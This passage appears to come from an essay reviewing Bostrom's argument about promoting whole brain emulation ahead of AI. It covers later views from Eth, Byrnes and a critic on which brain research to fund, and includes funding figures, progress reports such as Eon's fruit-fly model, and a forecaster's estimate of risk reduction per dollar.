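The third condition is hard to meet in 2026 because AI is far ahead of emulation. The fourth reflects how much work emulation requires. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so promoting it would matter mainly if all forms of machine intelligence came fairly late. Promoting it might suit someone who wanted superintelligence in time to prevent other disasters but feared getting AI before anyone could control it. Bostrom thought the timescales were too uncertain to give this argument much weight.

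Bostrom's reluctance also depends on giving the interests of future people the same weight as those of people alive today. If only the interests of existing people matter, he thinks faster progress towards emulation is probably desirable, since nearly all of them will otherwise die within a century and a superintelligence might be able to save them (pages 245 and 246).

In note 26, Bostrom suggests that people who do want to promote emulation support brain scanning rather than computer models of neurons. He doesn't explain why, but an AI engineer could directly use a model of how a piece of cortex works, while a scan still needs interpreting. He expects money for computer hardware to make little difference, because companies already have strong reasons to improve it. Better scanning would also make it more likely that the first emulations came from many different people, and that a shortage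 of computing power would slow their spread.

This advice has drawbacks. Salamon thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, and if so, funding scanners would do little to make emulation arrive sooner. A shortage of computing power would make it harder to run the first emulations at 100,000 times human speed, so they would lose much of the thinking time that was supposed to make the second transition safer. Scanning could also help AI developers, because laboratories would scan many pieces of brain before a whole one, and developers could search those scans for useful patterns of connection.

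Bostrom also considers whether emulation might lead to a slower takeoff, meaning a more gradual rise from human-level machines to superintelligence (page 243). Emulations might use computers less efficiently than AI does, and they might surpass people only in speed and numbers, without thinking any better. He isn't convinced, and neither is Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27*. She sees an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulation, which would make the transition faster. For example, an almost complete emulation might be useless until technicians fix the last serious fault, and then they would have a skilled worker they could copy a thousand times that afternoon.

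Grace also suggests that the chapter's many detailed lines of reasoning may be brittle, so that one mistaken step could reverse the conclusion. The worked example has this problem. With p2 at 25%, a push for emulation is worthwhile if spillover is unlikely enough, but with p2 at 27% it isn't worthwhile however unlikely spillover is. Nobody knows how to estimate p2 to within two percentage points.

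## Which brain research to support: later answers

Most later writers share Bostrom's fear that emulation research would help neuromorphic AI. They disagree about whether anyone can identify brain research that wouldn't. By 2026 it was also doubtful that emulation could arrive in time to matter.

### Neural probes

Eth accepts that neuromorphic AI is the most dangerous path, but he still wants emulation to come before synthetic AI. The makers of a synthetic AI must work out how to give it chosen values and how to specify values such as fairness precisely enough for a machine. A good emulation would already have such values. Eth also expects mistakes to matter less with emulations, because brains tolerate small disturbances and psychiatrists have some experience of recognising antisocial people. He adds that the world already had 7 billion minds of human ability and none had taken over. This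 is more reassuring about one emulation running at normal speed than about ten thousand copies working together.

Eth agrees with Bostrom that the second transition, to synthetic AI, would be the bigger danger. He thinks emulations would handle it better than we would, partly because people would probably choose to copy someone ethical. But he discusses the economist Robin Hanson's scenario in which employers copy whichever workers are most profitable. Those workers would be patient and careful, which would help, but their firms would compete fiercely and might skip safeguards. Eth concedes that market pressure could outweigh the preference for ethical people.

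Eth would speed up emulation only if doing so advanced it substantially more than neuromorphic AI, so that neuromorphic AI didn't become more likely to come first. He suggests developing nanoscale neural probes, which could record activity inside a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. Both paths need fast computers and neuroscience, but Eth argues that emulation also needs the probes because much of the brain's processing happens at a scale smaller than the cell. The probes would be useful but not essential for neuromorphic AI.

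Whether this works depends on how far apart the two arrival dates are. Suppose, with invented dates, that neuromorphic AI is due in 2040 and emulation in 2060, and that probes bring them forward by 2 and 15 years respectively. Neuromorphic AI still arrives first, in 2038, with emulation following in 2045, so the probes have sped up neuromorphic AI without changing the order. If emulation had been due in 2050, the same probes would have brought it forward to 2035, ahead of neuromorphic AI.

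Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds from one millisecond to the next, but they know much less about how its connections change over hours and days, because seeing those connections clearly under a microscope requires dead tissue. Eth is therefore right that emulation needs measurements from living brains. But the slow changes the probes would record are how a brain learns, and a company building neuromorphic AI would want to know about them more than almost anything else.

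### Wiring maps

In 2023 Steven Byrnes proposed supporting connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which. He expects wiring maps to reveal more about the innate drives of the steering subsystem than about how the cortex learns.

A map of an adult's cortex mostly records what that cortex has already learned. Byrnes compares it to the weights of a trained network, which are only indirect evidence about the procedure that set them. Neuroscientists also have thousands of papers on the cortex and a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Since the cortex is fairly uniform, he doubts that mapping the rest would add much.

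He expects maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem to add much more. Researchers have mostly studied the circuits there that matter for a well-known disease. They know a lot about hunger circuits, for example, because of obesity. A full map would help researchers decide which cells to study closely, though it wouldn't identify the cells behind compassion.

Bostrom also prefers scanning to modelling neurons, but his advice is for people who want emulation. Byrnes wants the maps even if nobody ever emulates a person, because they might help engineers give a brain-like AI kinder instincts. He would therefore value a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem alone. He would like it to be a human map, since he suspects our social drives differ even from chimpanzees'.

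He also counts a better chance of emulation as a small benefit. Anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it could probably already build brain-like AI, and he expects somebody to do that first. If a complete map of the human brain's wiring already existed by then, emulation might at least follow soon after.

A wiring map leaves out much of the brain's chemistry, including which signalling molecules each cell responds to, and Byrnes would like that information too. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but can't tell most receptors apart. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the connections. It can also label several kinds of receptor, so it looks like the better method for his purpose.

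### Partial emulations

Byrnes's critic in the 2026 debate argues that research aimed at emulating a person is harmful by default. The critic's concern is partial brain emulations, which model some of the features that make human brains powerful. One could be as small as an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. Some features are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will have some of them working long before they can emulate a whole person. AI developers could then train those parts into something capable before the emulation project had solved the rest.

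The critic thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, but that a complete emulation would be very valuable, because it could make itself more intelligent and perhaps protect humanity from other AI.

Eth's curve has a similar shape, but he plots safety against how closely a finished AI resembles a brain. A developer could avoid the low part of his curve by not building AI that only partly resembles a brain. But brain research has to pass through a partly finished stage, and other people may use the partial results.

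Emulation researchers might hope to get through the harmful stretch quickly by using machine learning to fill in what they can't measure. The critic worries that such a copy would slowly drift away from the original person, and also argues that it's much easier to train a model to be useful than to train it to be human. Filling the gaps this way would therefore make the model more capable faster than it made it more human, and it would show AI developers how to do the same thing.

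The project would be hard to keep secret until it succeeded, because it would need many people for many years. Staff change jobs, and even just knowing that something can be done helps outsiders do it.

Another idea is to copy a whole brain without understanding it. This might work with a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer that could simulate them all. With real equipment, researchers would have to build and test models of small pieces along the way. Anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a patch of cortex.

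A project could also leave out the slow changes through which brains learn, since an AI developer would want these most. But then the emulated person couldn't form lasting memories or new concepts. The critic expects such a person to be about as useful as the language models we already have.

The weakest step is the assumption that AI developers would want the parts. One participant pointed out that AI companies have no trouble improving their systems without them. The critic answered that emulation is supposed to help because a human mind can still do something that AI can't, so the research must at some point put that ability into a computer. This is a good answer to anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to Eth, who wants them largely for their values. A trustworthy mind could be worth having even if AI could already do everything that mind could do.

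The same participant noted that engineers can see every activation in a language model and still have no theory of intelligence, so a simulated brain might not provide one either. The critic thinks developers wouldn't need a theory. They could take the cortex of an emulated mouse, make it much larger, and train it, though nobody knows whether that would work.

### Whether to make an exception for connectomics

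Byrnes agrees with the critic about projects that aim to emulate a person. If he knew only that a project was emulation research, he would tentatively guess that it was harmful. But he wants to judge each kind of research by what people could learn from it.

Byrnes judges research by whether developers would need the result to build AGI. They need a powerful learning algorithm, so if it has to be the brain's, somebody will work it out whatever safety researchers do. But they can build AGI without knowing what makes people kind, so that may never be discovered unless somebody funds the research. Byrnes accepts that a big connectomics project could bring AGI slightly closer, but he thinks the risk is small enough to be worth taking.

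The critic says many AI safety researchers have already used this kind of argument, claiming their work would advance safety a lot and AI only a little. In the critic's view, the results were bad. The critic compares funders, who couldn't tell which projects were worth it, to buyers at a used-car lot where there is probably a good deal but they can't tell which car it is. Byrnes thinks this objection goes too far, and that people should learn from the bad arguments and make better ones.

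The critic also suspects that research on drives is safe only because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, and so won't solve alignment. It may not solve alignment completely, but even a partial understanding of human kindness could help someone building a brain-like AI, who would otherwise have to guess.

The critic and Byrnes also disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it can be delayed. The critic thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and hopes that treaties and social pressure could delay it further. In an example the critic admits is rough, shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years isn't worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come within 20 years, and that nobody can stop the basic research everywhere.

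Yet his own project is slow. He talks about a basic human wiring map in 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and says this long timeline is a reason to start now. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, a human map will be too late to help, and only animal maps or maps of small regions could be ready.

Byrnes has the better case on the narrower question of connectomics. The critic is confident that a successful emulation project would produce dangerous parts along the way, but doesn't claim to know whether wiring maps alone would do so.

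### Flourish

The critic cites Flourish, a company looking for the brain's core algorithm, as evidence that AI developers would seize on such results. *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* reports that Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded the company, and that its neuroscientists and AI researchers are doing biological experiments to find the basic algorithm of thought. They want AI that uses less electricity and can keep learning. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, from investors including Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm.

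If Flourish succeeds, the result will probably be neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense. He worried that a push for emulation would produce it by accident, but Flourish is looking for the algorithm on purpose. Emulation research may therefore make less difference than he feared, since others are already funding that search. On the other hand, Flourish could now use any helpful results that emulation researchers publish.

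The critic concedes that racing to emulate a person might be worthwhile if Flourish or a similar group had already found the dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal.

### How far emulation has got

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey that Max Schons and Isaak Freeman began in 2024. A 2026 forecast of whether emulation will matter for AI safety puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Flourish's one round of investment would fund the field at that rate for more than a decade.

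The most advanced simulation of a whole worm can crawl but can't learn. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's brain controlling a simulated body. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) describes it as the first complete wiring map to do so. The model has 139,255 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections.

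Eon plans to go on to mice and then humans. It says it has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and can now scan about one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take around 40 years and a human brain about 100,000. Eon says it is getting faster, and more microscopes would speed up the work. According to the 2026 forecast, with better equipment, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, for perhaps $4 billion.

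Other researchers are trying different approaches. A Stanford group plans to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, considers a small worm the most promising place to start. Scientists don't yet agree on what would make an emulation good enough.

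In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 Asimov Press essay that accompanied the survey, Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Even then, he expects a generic brain that can't learn, far short of a copy of a particular person.

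AI is much further along than emulation. Companies already sell AI systems that do a wide range of intellectual work, and the forecaster estimates that the world spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on AI research and development, thousands of times what it spends on emulation.

### Whether a late emulation would help

The forecaster expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. AGI could speed up emulation research, but technicians would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a human brain. These steps would take about six months if nearly everything went right, but more likely over a year.

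The first emulations would also be expensive. Each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. It could think at most about five times as fast as a person. At that speed, the six-month lead in Bostrom's example would give the emulations two and a half years to work on the control problem, instead of 50,000 years. Better chips and simpler models would make emulations faster and cheaper, but better chips would also help AI.

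The forecaster doubts that emulations would be especially trustworthy either. Drugs and small genetic differences can change how people learn and feel, so a small error in an emulation might leave it effectively drunk or insane.

Because AI would do most intellectual work better and more cheaply, the forecaster thinks emulations could matter only if governments agreed to pause AI development. Spending money on emulation now would then help only if it made emulations arrive before the pause collapsed, when they would otherwise have arrived too late. Suppose the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build, and the spending saves *d* months. The chance that the saved time makes the difference is roughly

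*d* × *h* × e^(−*hT*).

The chance that extra funding gets emulations finished before the pause ends is small if the pause is very stable, because they will arrive in time without it, and also if the pause is very fragile, because they will be too late even with it. The forecaster assumes that emulations take 12 months and that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months. The chance is then at most about 0.9%, and the forecaster uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

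Next comes a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, and a 10% chance that the world manages a pause if they are. Finally, the forecaster supposes that getting emulations in time would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything gives

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003.

So $100 million would lower the risk by three in a million. The forecaster expresses this as 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. A $10 million grant would lower the risk more per dollar, at 1.5 basis points per billion, and might be worth making, while a $1 billion grant would achieve only 0.05.

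Most of these inputs are guesses. If both of the 10% chances were 30%, the benefit would be nine times as large.

The calculation also leaves out the harm Bostrom worried about. The forecaster separately estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days, and calls this negligible. For this estimate, the forecaster assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience.

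Losing even 0.8 days may be too much when the benefit is so small. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year to prepare for AGI would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. But the forecaster's most likely figure for neuroscience's contribution is zero, in which case there would be no such harm.

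The 0.8-day figure is also an average based largely on the past, when neuroscience contributed very little to AI. Byrnes's critic doesn't dispute that history, but says this is because brain emulation hasn't got very far. The figure and the critic could both be right, since a modest grant might achieve almost nothing, good or bad, while a programme large enough to succeed would also be dangerous.

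### Whether the order can still change

Ordinary research funding can no longer put emulation ahead of synthetic AI, because even a tenfold increase would leave emulation with a tiny fraction of the money that AI gets.

A pause in AI development could change the order. The forecaster thinks emulation might be worth having only during a pause. The critic thinks emulation research would undermine a pause, because it would keep producing the kind of algorithms that the pause was meant to prevent. By Schons's dates, a pause that began before AGI would have to last until at least the late 2040s. One that began after AGI might need to last only a year or so, but AI systems would then do much of the work of building the emulation, and people would already have to trust them with it.

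The race between emulation and neuromorphic AI looks nearly as one-sided. Flourish has more money than the whole field of emulation, and it doesn't have to reproduce a person.

Funders can still influence whether scientists understand the brain's innate drives before they work out how the cortex learns. Few researchers study the drives that make people kind, so a modest amount of money could make a noticeable difference. The research would help only if someone then built a brain-like AI and chose to use the findings.
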